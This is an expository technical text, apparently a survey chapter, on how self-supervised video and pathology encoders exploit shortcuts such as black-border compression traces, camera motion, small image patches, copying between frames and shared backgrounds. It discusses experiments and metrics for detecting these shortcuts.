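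The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier can't replace the count either. The classifier picks the label that gets the most votes from the query's neighbours, so it can be right even when most of them belong to other classes, as *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) points out for photographs. Some of the neighbours in that paper shared the query's colour or background but not its class.

Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) counted neighbours this way in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, using seven pretrained encoders and microscope images of prostate tissue from nine slides, each from a different patient. Between 55% and 64% of an image's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide, compared with 11.1% by chance. One encoder, HistoEncoder, had a same-slide share of 62% but was also the most accurate (59.7%) at grading tissue from a slide it had no labelled examples of. An encoder can record both source and content, so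 a high same-source share alone doesn't show that the content is missing.

### What neighbour inspection misses

It is easy to pick flattering pictures of nearest neighbours, even unintentionally. Counting how many neighbours match the query helps only if the queries are representative. *MATA* (2026) counts how many of a gymnastics video's five nearest neighbours have the same label, and reports an average of 4.00 for its own method and 0.85 for frozen CLIP. The average covers 20 queries from five pairs of classes that the method's designers selected because they are easy to confuse. This is good evidence that the method separates those classes, but a random sample of videos might give a much smaller gap.

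Distance can also hide information that the embedding contains. If 250 of an embedding's 256 numbers encode the background and six encode the pose, all on a similar scale, the background determines nearly every neighbour. A linear probe can still predict the pose accurately by giving those six numbers large weights.

In *W2Rep*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model to predict the features of one video frame from another, with the help of a summary of the clip. For each validation clip in a collection of short, everyday actions with 174 labels, they then found the clip with the nearest summary. It had the same label in 11.30% of cases, compared with 0.86% for a random clip. The figure was 10.24% after they shuffled the frames of every clip, and 7.14% when they used one frame repeated eight times, so the matches depended little on frame order and came mostly from what a single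 frame shows.

However, the accuracy of a linear probe on the same summaries fell from 19.49% with ordered frames to 8.53% with shuffled ones and 2.84% with the repeated frame. The summaries contained information about order that had little effect on the neighbour search. The probe's drop isn't strictly comparable with the neighbour search's, because Huang and colleagues trained the probe on ordered clips only, while the neighbour search compared shuffled clips with other shuffled clips.

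Removing the source video from the search doesn't remove cues that several videos share. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained an encoder on 221 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. They excluded the query's recording from the search and still found matching kitchens, picture books and patios with play mats. They take this as a sign that the encoder represents recurring scenes. But a child sees the same kitchen on many days, so the encoder could produce these matches by recognising either kitchens in general or that particular room.

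The shared cue can even outweigh the action. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the query shows a person driving a screw into a fixture, and the nearest video from another episode shows the opposite action with a nearly identical fixture, viewpoint and background. The printed clock in the harbour example would also remain as a cue after the source video was removed.

If the shared cue is known in advance, one can count how many nearest neighbours share it. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, did this with tissue images, whose colours vary with each hospital's staining procedure. For each image, they took the 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only one of ten encoders scored above 1, at 1.2. For another encoder, more than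 95% of the closest neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from the same centre as the query image.

Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre count on both sides of this ratio and pull it towards 1. A later version, which *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses, first excludes images from the same physical unit and then counts only the neighbours that can distinguish the two explanations:

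$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_{i} SO_{i}}{\sum_{i} (SO_{i} + OS_{i})}$$

For image $i$, $SO_{i}$ is the number of neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and $OS_{i}$ is the number with a different class from the same centre. Suppose that of 50 neighbours, 30 share both class and centre, 5 share only the class and 15 share only the centre. The first ratio divides same-class neighbours by same-centre neighbours, giving 35/45, or 0.78, which suggests a near balance. The later ratio, $SO_{i}/(SO_{i} + OS_{i})$, leaves out the 30 neighbours that share both and gives 5/20, or 0.25, so the centre dominates. For video, the two counts could be the same action in a different setting and a different action in the same setting. The collection would need both kinds of pairs, as well as setting labels.

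Detecting cues that nobody has thought to label requires testing on recordings from elsewhere. Eslami, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *SurgCBVR*, built such a test from 679 surgical cases in eight public datasets. The task is to find clips that show the same stage of an operation as a query clip. The search excludes clips from the query's own case, and every clip has 125 frames, so its length can't reveal the stage. Frozen encoders barely beat a baseline that used only timing. Small networks trained on top of the encoders did better, but they lost up to half their accuracy when the query and the searched clips came from different datasets, with different hospitals and equipment.

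## Telling forward from backward video by black borders and camera moves

Misra and colleagues counted a sequence of frames and its exact reverse as equally correct, so their network never had to learn which way time runs. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) made telling forward clips from reversed ones the network's whole task, which random guessing gets right half the time.

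Many everyday events look wrong in reverse. Water flows downhill, smoke spreads, and people usually walk in the direction they face. Wei and colleagues hoped that a network trained to tell forward from backward video would learn about physics and human behaviour, and that its features would help recognise actions.

The network receives only optical flow, without colours or textures. A motionless wall produces no flow while the camera is still, and recognising the room wouldn't help the network tell the direction, because every clip appears once forward and once backward. But a camera move produces flow across the whole picture, and even a faint flicker in brightness can register as movement.

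In an extended version of the paper, Wei and colleagues also tested the network on simulated billiards. When the balls lost no energy to friction or collisions, their motion followed the same rules forward and backward, and the network scored 50%. It scored 97% when the balls lost energy only to friction, and 95% when they lost it only in collisions. The 50% control shows that the training procedure itself didn't reveal the direction. In downloaded videos, effects of the camera, editing or compression might still reveal it.

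### Black borders

The network scored 98% on UCF101, the collection of action clips that Misra and colleagues used. That is suspiciously high, since people scored only 81% to 83% on two other large collections. About 46% of the UCF101 videos have black borders, and compression leaves a trace in those borders.

Most video formats store a complete picture only occasionally and encode the frames in between mostly as differences from other frames, often earlier ones. This introduces small errors, which can make a pure black border slightly brighter. Wei and colleagues found that this brightness changes asymmetrically over time. For example, errors might build up gradually and vanish at the next complete picture, so in reverse they would appear suddenly and then fade slowly. The motion estimated by optical flow in the border then differs between forward and backward playback, even though nothing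 there moves.

When the researchers set the borders to zero and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 90%. If the whole drop came from the videos with borders, accuracy on those videos fell by about 17 points. Zeroing the borders removes none of the scene, so the drop is strong evidence that the network had used the trace.

### Finding camera moves by clustering

To find out what else the network relied on, Wei and colleagues took the 1,000 test clips it classified most confidently and extracted their features from just before the final layer. They sorted these into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar lists of numbers. They also estimated the camera's movement in each clip by finding the geometric transformation that best lines up the frames, ignoring points that don't fit, such as those on a moving person.

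In some clusters the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. A zoom-in played backwards is a zoom-out, so if camera operators zoom in more often than out, the zoom predicts whether the video is playing forward or backward, whatever the camera is pointing at.

This method doesn't depend on anyone's choice of query images, and it focuses on clips that gave the network strong evidence. A person still has to work out what the clips in a cluster have in common. The method could also miss a cue that helps a little with every clip, because such a cue might not form its own cluster.

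Camera movement was significant in 73% of the UCF101 videos. Wei and colleagues tested its effect using the videos that software could stabilise well. With the borders already blanked, accuracy on these videos was 88% before stabilisation and 75% after.

### What a fall in accuracy can show

If accuracy falls after a network is retrained on video with a cue removed, the cue supplied information that the network couldn't fully replace from the rest of the video. The size of the fall doesn't measure how often the original network relied on the cue, because a network can classify a clip with both a border trace and a zoom from either one, so removing only one may lower accuracy only slightly. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the original network ignored the cue either, since the retrained network may have switched to another.

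Stabilising the video can also destroy content. People who film a diver tilt the camera to follow the fall, so the camera's movement carries information about the action. Stabilisation cancels that movement and resamples the picture, which can make the optical flow less accurate. Some of the 13-point drop may therefore reflect lost information about the scene. One could estimate the damage from resampling by retraining on clips whose frames are shifted and resampled just as much, but without cancelling the camera's movement.

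### A null result for compression

In *Seeing the Arrow of Time* (2014), Pickup, Pan and colleagues had already tried to suppress compression traces by shrinking high-definition YouTube clips. They also filmed 13 clips of rolling tennis balls with a camera that compressed each frame separately, so compression could not reveal the direction. Their classifier, which used patterns of local motion, identified the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 clips.

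To test the cue directly, Wei and colleagues collected 16,900 shots from videos that were uncompressed or compressed frame by frame, removed the borders, and kept shots that they could stabilise. Then they made two more copies of the collection with H.264, a common format that compresses frames with reference to one another. They encoded one copy with the frames in their natural order and the other in reverse.

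The network trained on forward-encoded clips scored 58.9% on forward-encoded clips and 58.8% on backward-encoded ones. If it had relied on the compression trace, its accuracy would have dropped on the backward-encoded clips, possibly below 50%, because the trace there would indicate the opposite direction. All nine combinations of training and test copies gave accuracies between 58.1% and 59.1%. With at most about 5,000 test shots, sampling error alone could explain such small differences.

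The result rules out a strong compression cue for this network with these H.264 settings. It is weaker evidence about other networks, because this one uses optical flow, which discards much of the fine pixel detail that compression alters. The network also learned little from any version of this collection, never scoring more than about nine points above chance.

*No More Shortcuts* cites Wei and colleagues for the claim that compression artefacts are a shortcut in video. This is partly right, since the trace in the black borders comes from compression. But when Wei and colleagues tested compression specifically, with the borders removed, they found no such shortcut.

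### The cleaned network compared with people

Wei and colleagues then blanked borders and stabilised the camera in two larger collections. This left about 147,000 of 1.7 million Flickr videos and 58,000 of 266,000 videos from Kinetics, a dataset of human actions. The network and people both scored 81% on Flickr, while on Kinetics the network scored 79% and people 83%. The people were recruited online, judged random subsets, and saw clips of the same length as the network's input.

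People and the network may use different cues even though their scores are equal. The network trained on Flickr scored 71% on Kinetics, eight points below the one trained on Kinetics. The network trained on Kinetics scored 73% on Flickr, also eight points below the one trained on Flickr. The difference could come from subject matter, since Flickr also includes natural scenes, or from filming habits that remained after the cleaning. Maps of the regions that contributed most to the answer are more encouraging, because they highlight things like waterfalls and people walking.

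The researchers also collected 67 shots that film-makers had deliberately reversed in Hollywood films. The Flickr network recognised 76% of them as reversed, and people 80%. These shots help check whether the network relies on traces of compression, because distributors compress a film in the order viewers see it, so a network using those traces would tend to answer "forward". But every clip runs backwards, so a bias towards answering "backward" would raise the score, and with 67 clips the margin of error is about ten points either way.

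People have the opposite bias and tend to judge clips as playing forward. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people misjudged 39% of reversed clips but only 9% of forward ones. Averaging the two error rates hides this bias.

### Value for action recognition

To see whether the features were useful, Wei and colleagues trained the pretrained networks further on UCF101's action labels. They either trained only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained features frozen, or trained all layers:

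| Pretraining | Last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 38.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet labels | 47.9% | 84.1% |
| Direction, on UCF101 | 58.6% | 86.3% |
| Direction, on Flickr | 57.2% | 84.1% |
| Direction, on Kinetics | 55.3% | 79.4% |

The frozen features are clearly better than random ones, so the network learned something about actions from direction alone. They also beat the ImageNet features, though those were learned from photographs and may be poorly suited to optical flow. When all layers are trained, Flickr pretraining only ties with ImageNet and Kinetics pretraining gains 0.1 points over random weights, which contradicts Wei and colleagues' statement that direction pretraining consistently outperforms both alternatives.

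With ordinary colour frames and the same AlexNet architecture, pretraining on direction also did better than pretraining on frame order, reaching 55.3% on UCF101 compared with 50.9% for Misra and colleagues' method. *TransRank* (2022), which pretrains a network to recognise several changes to a clip's timing, found that adding shuffled clips made the features worse for later tasks. A possible reason to prefer reversal to shuffling is that a network can spot a shuffle from a few frames, without learning about the rest of the clip.

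### Playback speed and a test on outside footage

Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues (2020) ran a more convincing test for artificial cues in *SpeedNet*. Their network must tell whether a clip plays at normal or double speed. They make the fast version by dropping frames from a Kinetics video. This also changes the timing of any compression traces, so the network might detect the missing frames instead of judging whether a dancer moves unnaturally fast.

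As safeguards, they resized clips at random, which blurs compression marks, and varied how many frames the program skipped, so that "normal" clips sometimes had missing frames too. They also put the normal and fast versions of each clip in the same training batch, the group of examples the network processes before each update.

They tested the network on Kinetics and on Need for Speed, a set of 100 videos filmed at 240 frames a second. For Need for Speed, they kept every tenth frame for normal speed and every twentieth for double speed. Both versions therefore have missing frames and lack the artificial cues found in Kinetics.

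| Safeguards used in training | Kinetics | Need for Speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 57.4% |
| Random resizing | 90.0% | 57.7% |
| Resizing and varied skipping | 88.2% | 59.3% |
| Resizing, varied skipping and shared batches | 75.6% | 73.6% |

With the safeguards, accuracy fell by 21 points on Kinetics but rose by 16 on Need for Speed. If the safeguards had only destroyed information, accuracy should have fallen on both collections. The network had been using a shortcut on Kinetics, and without it learned something that carries over to other footage. Most of the improvement came with the shared batches, although adding the safeguards in a different order could change that. A simple classifier that received only the average amount of motion in each frame scored about 55% on both collections, so the final network must use more than average motion.

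SpeedNet's pretraining raised action recognition accuracy on UCF101 from 73.8% to 81.1%. But neither Benaim and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues compared action recognition after pretraining with and without the artificial cues, so their experiments show that networks use these cues but not how much worse the learned features are as a result. The best measurements of that effect are still those Minderer and colleagues made using shortcuts they added deliberately.

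A newer speed estimator, which Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) present in *Seeing Fast and Slow*, also learns from clips with dropped frames. If a program speeds up a clip $V$ by a factor $k$ to make $V^{k}$, the predicted speed $f$ should rise by the same factor, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left[\log f(V^{k}) - \log\left(k \cdot f(V)\right)\right]^{2}$$

A network could lower this loss by detecting dropped frames. Wu and colleagues tested their network on 111 web videos whose titles or descriptions state the playback speed. The rank correlation between predicted and true speeds (1 is a perfect ordering) was 0.706, compared with 0.331 for SpeedNet and 0.783 for people. This is good evidence that the network doesn't rely on a shortcut that works only on artificially accelerated clips. However, slow-motion footage tends to have less motion blur, so sharpness may account for part of the score.

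### Direction in recent models

Predicting a video's direction is again being used as a training task, now for models that combine vision and language. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses selected clips from UCF101, where Wei and colleagues found both the border and the camera cue. Each example contains a clip and its reversal, separated by two seconds of black, and the model has to pick the reversed one. Any border or camera cues left in the clips would help with this task too.

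Most of the vision-language models that Matta and colleagues tested in 2025 judged direction with near 50% accuracy, which is chance, while people scored 89.2% on the same clips. Models that score at chance are at least not exploiting production cues, but a high score would need the checks described above before anyone could take it as evidence that a model understands cause and effect.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) uses a measure that compression traces would find it harder to inflate. It reverses a clip and looks at how the embedding and the predicted action change, with the encoder frozen. The score is

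$$\mathrm{DSCS} = r_{\text{sem}} \times (1 - \cos_{\text{rev}})$$

Here $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the share of changed predictions that switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling, and $\cos_{\text{rev}}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the clip and its reversal. A compression trace could make the two embeddings differ, but it wouldn't by itself turn "pushing" into "pulling". V-JEPA models, which are JEPAs for video, scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism. The score is a product, so a model can score higher either because a larger share of its changed predictions switch to the opposite action or because its embeddings change more when the clip is reversed. Only the first is direct evidence that the encoder represents the direction of an action.

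## Frame-order tasks solved from small image patches

Besides cues from filming and compression, such as black borders and zooms, a network can solve a timing task from ordinary pixels of the scene by comparing one small spot across frames, without using the pixels around it. In *No More Shortcuts* (AAAI 2024), Dave, Jenni and Shah demonstrated this for two tasks they designed.

Both tasks use eight frames of an unlabelled video. An image encoder processes each frame separately, and a transformer, a network that combines every item in a sequence with all the others, then processes the eight embeddings together. In the first task, a program picks frames at regular intervals and replaces up to half of them with frames from other moments in the same video. The network has to classify each frame as in place or out of place. In the second task, the program moves ahead by a randomly chosen 1, 4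 or 8 frames at each step, and the network has to identify the size of each step.

Older tasks, such as the order check of Misra and colleagues, required one prediction for the whole sequence. When Dave and colleagues trained a network on tasks of this kind, it was 99% accurate at checking order and 96% accurate at identifying a single skip rate, so it had little left to learn. Requiring a prediction for every frame lowered these figures to 87% and 55%. It also improved the features, raising the accuracy of a linear probe for the actions in UCF101 from 86.4% to 89.3% with the order task and from 86.7% to 88.1% with the skip-rate task.

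But a harder task can still have a shortcut. Suppose a shadow moves slowly across a wall behind a dancer, so that a small patch of the wall darkens steadily from frame to frame. The network can then solve the task without any information about the dancer, because a frame in which the patch is suddenly bright again is probably out of place, and the amount of darkening between two frames indicates how many frames the program skipped.

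### The restricted-input test

To test whether a small patch is enough to solve the task, Dave and colleagues trained the network on whole frames of 224×224 pixels and, separately, on patches of 32×32 pixels, about 2% of the area. For each size, they tried using the same crop for all eight frames of a training clip and adding a separate random crop for each frame.

| Cropping | Input | Out-of-order score | Skip-rate accuracy |
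|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all frames | Whole frame | 87.6 | 57.9% |
| Same for all frames | Patch | 78.2 | 52.3% |
| Different for each frame | Whole frame | 84.1 | 56.8% |
| Different for each frame | Patch | 26.1 | 33.1% |

These numbers mean little without the chance levels. Guessing the skip rate is right 33.3% of the time, because the three rates are equally common. The out-of-order score is a mean average precision. To compute each average precision, one ranks the frames from most to least suspicious, records at each misplaced frame what share of the frames ranked so far are misplaced, and averages these shares. In a long random ranking, these shares stay close to the overall share of misplaced frames, so the chance score is roughly that overall share. The program draws the overall share uniformly between 0 and 50%, for an average of 25%. However, the published pseudo-code rounds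 the number of replaced frames down to 0, 1, 2 or 3 out of eight, which would put chance nearer 19%.

With the same crop for all frames, the patch network kept about 85% of the whole-frame network's advantage over chance on the first task (53 of 63 points) and 77% on the second (19 of 25). With a different crop for each frame, it kept almost none of it. The whole-frame network lost only a few points under the same change, so the tasks were still solvable with access to the rest of the scene.

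Cropping each frame separately breaks the comparison because a given patch no longer shows the same part of the scene in every frame. Each crop keeps 80% of the frame's area on average, and the program enlarges it back to full size. A square crop of that size is about 200 pixels wide, and its position can vary by up to 24 pixels, so after enlargement the same spot on the wall can shift by as much as 26 pixels between two frames. That shift is most of a patch's width and is unrelated to frame order.

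The test shows that a patch was enough to solve the task, but not that the whole-frame network relied on patches. It also can't rule out a less direct shortcut after the frames are cropped separately. A network that sees the whole frame could use the background to realign the frames, then compare small spots as before. A patch network sees too little of the background to do this.

### What removing the shortcut gained

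Dave and colleagues compared the learned features with and without the shortcut, a comparison missing from the speed and direction experiments. They took an encoder pretrained without labels on ImageNet photographs, trained it further on UCF101 videos, and froze it. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe and the share of test clips whose nearest neighbour among the training clips shows the same action. HMDB51 is a collection of about 6,800 film clips of 51 actions.

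| Training on video | UCF101 neighbour | UCF101 probe | HMDB51 neighbour | HMDB51 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 85.1% | 41.4% | 50.2% |
| Contrastive learning only | 80.2% | 85.3% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| Both timing tasks added, same crop | 82.5% | 87.8% | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Both timing tasks added, separate crops | 84.7% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 58.7% |

Separate crops improved all four results by 2 to 4 points and roughly doubled the gain from adding the timing tasks to contrastive learning. The shortcut had therefore lowered the results, but the network still learned useful features while it was available. The drop was far smaller than the 64 points that the rotation task lost to a planted arrow. One reason is that this encoder started with good features from photographs, so even a useless video task might have done limited damage.

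Two further results count against the idea that some of the gain came from more varied training pictures in general. Changing the colours of each frame separately, on top of the crops, lowered all four results by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and mirroring frames at random lowered them by 0.6 to 2.1 points. Mirroring single frames makes a person walking right seem to turn around, so it probably destroys information about motion that the network should learn.

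Difficulty alone also doesn't reliably predict how useful a task is for pretraining. When the misplaced frames came from at most 8 frames outside the clip instead of at most 64, the out-of-order score fell from 74.4 to 61.2, and probe accuracy on UCF101 fell from 89.9% to 88.4%. Frames that close can look nearly right in the wrong place, which makes some of the answers arbitrary.

### Copying between frames in masked video

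Comparing small spots across frames also helps a network fill in missing parts of a video. In masked modelling, a program hides most of a clip and the network predicts the hidden part from the rest. Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, divide a 16-frame clip into blocks that are 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames long. An encoder processes only the visible blocks, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. The loss is the mean squared error over the set $\Omega$ of hidden blocks:

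$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{p \in \Omega} \lVert I(p) - \hat{I}(p) \rVert^{2}$$

Here $I(p)$ denotes the true normalised pixels of block $p$, and $\hat{I}(p)$ denotes the predicted ones. If nothing moves, the block at the same position a moment later has almost the same pixels, so a network can lower the loss by copying it.

The mask affects how often copying is possible. Each position in the picture has eight blocks in sequence. If the program hides 75% of all blocks at random, a hidden block has a $1 - 0.75^{7}$, or 87%, chance of having at least one visible block among the seven others at its position. Hiding 90% lowers that chance to 52%. Tong and colleagues reduce it to zero with tube masking, which hides the same positions in every frame. Tube masking works only where little moves, because a moving object can leave its tube and appear in a visible block. *MGMAE* (2023)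 therefore shifts the mask with the optical flow.

In the same year, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022) independently tested the same kinds of mask in *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* and reached a different conclusion. Both groups pretrained a network, fine-tuned all of it on action labels, and measured its accuracy. The first two columns of results come from Tong and colleagues, who tested a smaller network on Kinetics and on Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. Many of the 174 labels in Something-Something V2 depend on the movement.

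| Masking | Smaller network, Something-Something | Smaller network, Kinetics | Larger network, Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, 90% hidden | 69.6% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Random, 90% hidden | 68.3% | 79.5% | 84.4% |
| Whole frames, 87.5% hidden | 61.5% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| No pretraining | 32.6% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Tube masking scored 1.3 and 0.5 points higher than random masking in one study and 0.9 points lower in the other. Feichtenhofer and colleagues argue that tubes make the task too hard when 90% of the clip is hidden, because they leave too little information. Copying did little harm at this ratio. On Something-Something, tube masking gained 37 points over no pretraining and random masking gained nearly 36, although about half of the blocks hidden by random masking had a visible counterpart. Further training on labels may have repaired some of the damage, so the difference could be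 larger in frozen embeddings.

Tong and colleagues attribute the poor result for hiding whole frames to the task being too easy, since the network can copy from the frames that remain. Feichtenhofer and colleagues think the task is too hard, because the network has to predict most of a clip from one or two moments. The results from Feichtenhofer and colleagues fit the second explanation better, since hiding 75% of the moments gave 79.1%, while hiding 87.5%, which leaves less to copy from, gave 75.4%.

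### What current video encoders do

High masking ratios are still in use. *TrackMAE* (2026) finds that hiding 90% works best for predicting pixels, while 80% works better for predicting CLIP's features. Tube masking is also still in use. *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (Iqbal, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) arranges a clip's frames in a grid, as one large picture, and hides the same positions in each frame to prevent information from leaking between frames. The method has no decoder and trains the encoder to give the masked and complete grids similar embeddings.

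The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes how V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 predict the features of hidden regions. InternVideo-Next combines masked reconstruction with feature prediction. Predicting features instead of pixels doesn't by itself prevent copying, because a motionless region can also have nearly the same features in neighbouring frames.

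Two papers disagree about how V-JEPA masks video. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* reports that V-JEPA models respond strongly to reversed video and attributes this to a mask that hides future patches and leaves earlier ones visible. In *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders*, Zoran, Parthasarathy and colleagues write that V-JEPA hides random parts of the entire clip and treats both directions of time alike. If they are right, the sensitivity to direction must have another cause.

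Their own encoder, RVM, is trained on a task that includes copying. It processes four complete frames in sequence, and a decoder then reconstructs a frame 4 to 48 frames later, with 95% of that frame hidden. The network can copy a motionless wall straight from the earlier frames, but it has to work out where moving objects went, which is useful for tracking. On DAVIS, a test of following an object's outline through a video, the large version of RVM scored 66.0, compared with 54.3 for VideoMAE and 47.5 for V-JEPA 2. Matching small regions across frames is close to the goal for object tracking, although it is a shortcut for an encoder meant to recognise actions.

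An experiment with a small version of RVM suggests which downstream tasks need more than matching. With one complete earlier frame, accuracy was 41.0% on Something-Something and 39.3% on Kinetics. With four, which also show how things were moving, it rose to 52.3% on Something-Something but only to 39.7% on Kinetics.

### Models that ignore frame order

While the networks above get the frame order right for the wrong reason, a network trained to name actions may not use the order at all. *Time Is MattEr* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested video transformers that others had trained on human labels by shuffling the frames of the test clips. On a sample from Kinetics, accuracy stayed almost the same. On Something-Something, TimeSformer-L's accuracy fell only from 62.0% to 55.1%, while Motionformer-L's fell from 68.1% to 40.7%.

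Stable accuracy after shuffling can mean that the model doesn't use frame order or that the test doesn't require it. The two results on Something-Something separate these explanations to some extent, because both models were tested on the same clips and one lost four times as much accuracy as the other. To examine the effect of the test, Yun and colleagues trained TimeSformer on 16 actions that a person can recognise without knowing the frame order, and separately on six that require it. Shuffling the frames left accuracy on the first group at 84.1% and lowered it on the second from 84.9% to 57.0%.

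Many newer tests have the same weakness. In *What Happens When* (2025), two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a video question-answering model, kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the order of events.

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) turns the comparison into a measure:

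$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ord}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(c_{i}^{\mathrm{ord}} - c_{i}^{\mathrm{shuf}}\right)$$

For question $i$ of $n$, $c_{i}^{\mathrm{ord}}$ is 1 if the model answers correctly with the frames in order and 0 if not, and $c_{i}^{\mathrm{shuf}}$ is the same for shuffled frames. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with ordered frames and 62 with shuffled ones, the difference in accuracy is 0.08. A third run without frames shows how many questions the model can answer from text alone. The error estimate comes from resampling whole videos, as with the neighbour counts.

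Shuffling also removes no frames, so a model that keeps its accuracy may still be combining information from several of them. Retesting with a single frame can reveal this. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) used both controls on frozen models and found that some of their success could come from combining several frames, regardless of order. On one of its benchmarks, the largest loss was 49.2 points from shuffling (LTX-Video) and 84.4 points from using a single frame (V-JEPA).

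A large drop in accuracy on shuffled video is hard to interpret. Shuffling creates sudden jumps that no real video has, and a model can fail because the input is strange. Training can also increase the drop, as when Yun and colleagues trained TimeSformer to give low-confidence answers for shuffled clips. On Something-Something, its accuracy on shuffled clips fell from 41.3% to 10.9%, while its accuracy on ordered clips barely rose, from 62.1% to 62.7%, so the gap between the two more than doubled.

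When the model was also trained to predict each frame's position, it scored 86.3% on ordered clips of the 16 actions that don't depend on order and 40.0% on shuffled ones. The actions were just as recognisable after shuffling, so the model must have been reacting to the shuffle itself. A network may be able to detect shuffling from a small image patch, such as part of a wall.

The drop in accuracy from shuffling frames is more convincing when accuracy on ordered video also rises. *ORDO* (2026) trains video question-answering models on examples whose answers depend on frame order. Shuffling or reversing the frames of TOMATO, a benchmark of questions about motion, lowered the original models' accuracy by about 9 points and the newly trained models' by 24 to 30. On these altered frames, the trained models scored within 2.3 points of the originals, so nearly all of their improvement depended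 on order. Shuffling pairs of neighbouring frames while keeping each pair together recovered only about 1.5 points. The models were therefore using order across more than two adjacent frames, which they could not get from comparing neighbouring patches alone.

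## Neighbouring frames as matching pairs in contrastive learning

Some pretraining tasks train a network to predict frame order or playback speed. Contrastive learning on video uses time only to choose which inputs form a pair. The positive is a frame recorded shortly before or after the anchor, and the negatives come from elsewhere.

### Why neighbouring frames

Objects usually persist from one moment to the next while their appearance changes. When a dog turns its head, thousands of pixels may differ between two frames less than a second apart, but both frames show a dog. An encoder that gives the two frames similar embeddings has learned to ignore the turn. Video supplies real changes in viewpoint, pose and lighting, whereas with photographs a program has to imitate such variation by cropping and recolouring.

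Slow feature analysis, which dates from 2002, turns this idea into a training rule. Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Slow and steady feature analysis*, write its simplest form as

$$R' = \sum_{(j,k) \in \mathcal{N}} d(z_{j}, z_{k})$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs and $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. An encoder that outputs zeros for every frame brings this sum to zero, which is collapse. The contrastive form prevents that by including frames that aren't neighbours:

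$$R = \sum_{(j,k)} \left[ p_{jk}\, d(z_{j}, z_{k}) + (1 - p_{jk}) \max(\delta - d(z_{j}, z_{k}),\, 0) \right]$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is 1 if the two frames lie within a chosen time window and 0 otherwise. Non-neighbours add to the loss only when they are closer than the margin $\delta$. With a margin of 1, a non-neighbouring pair at distance 0.3 adds 0.7, and a pair at distance 1.2 adds nothing. Once the encoder can use some cue to place neighbours together and all other pairs at least a margin apart, the loss does not train it to learn anything else. InfoNCE has no fixed margin, but it also approaches zero when the positive scores far above every negative.

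### What the negatives rule out

Many things stay the same between frames a second apart, such as a dog, the wall behind it, the camera's compression, and the minute on a clock. The choice of negatives determines which of these is enough to identify the positive.

If every negative comes from another video, the encoder only needs to recognise the recording, which it can do from the wall. Taking all the negatives from the anchor's own video makes the wall useless, because every candidate shows it, but the encoder can then use anything that changes steadily with time, such as a clock, the angle of the sun or a slow drift of the camera. In the harbour recording, "14:05" separates the positive from every frame filmed in another minute, whether or not a ferry is in view. The task is then close to classification with each stretch of time as a class.

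Negatives from the same video also make everything that lasts for the whole recording useless for finding the positive, including content. If the same dog is in every frame, recognising it as a dog doesn't help. The argument for using neighbouring frames was that objects persist, but these negatives remove the benefit of representing the most persistent ones.

In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of negatives affects an encoder trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a maze. Each recorded game had its own maze. When the negatives came from other games, the encoder picked the positive with nearly 100% accuracy. But the distances between embeddings correlated poorly with the number of moves between positions, and the embeddings formed a tight cluster for each maze.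 The researchers then put two pairs from each game into a batch, so that some negatives showed the same maze. The correlation rose, and a search program that used the embeddings to choose its moves solved more puzzles.

They explain the change with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the anchor, $X^{+}$ the positive, and $C$ the part of the scene that never changes, such as the walls. If the anchor shows $C$ completely, then

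$$I(X; X^{+} \mid C) = I(X; X^{+}) - I(X^{+}; C)$$

Ordinary temporal training raises an estimate of $I(X; X^{+})$, which includes the information two frames share because they show the same walls. When all the candidates have the same walls, that information can't identify the positive, so the encoder has to use what else the frames share. For example, if a frame and its neighbour share 10 bits and the walls account for 8, the encoder has to find the positive with the other 2.

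In Sokoban those remaining bits are the positions of the player and the boxes, which a planner needs, but in a video with a printed clock they could be the time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the negatives control which cue an encoder uses, but it doesn't show that negatives from the same video generally make it use image content.

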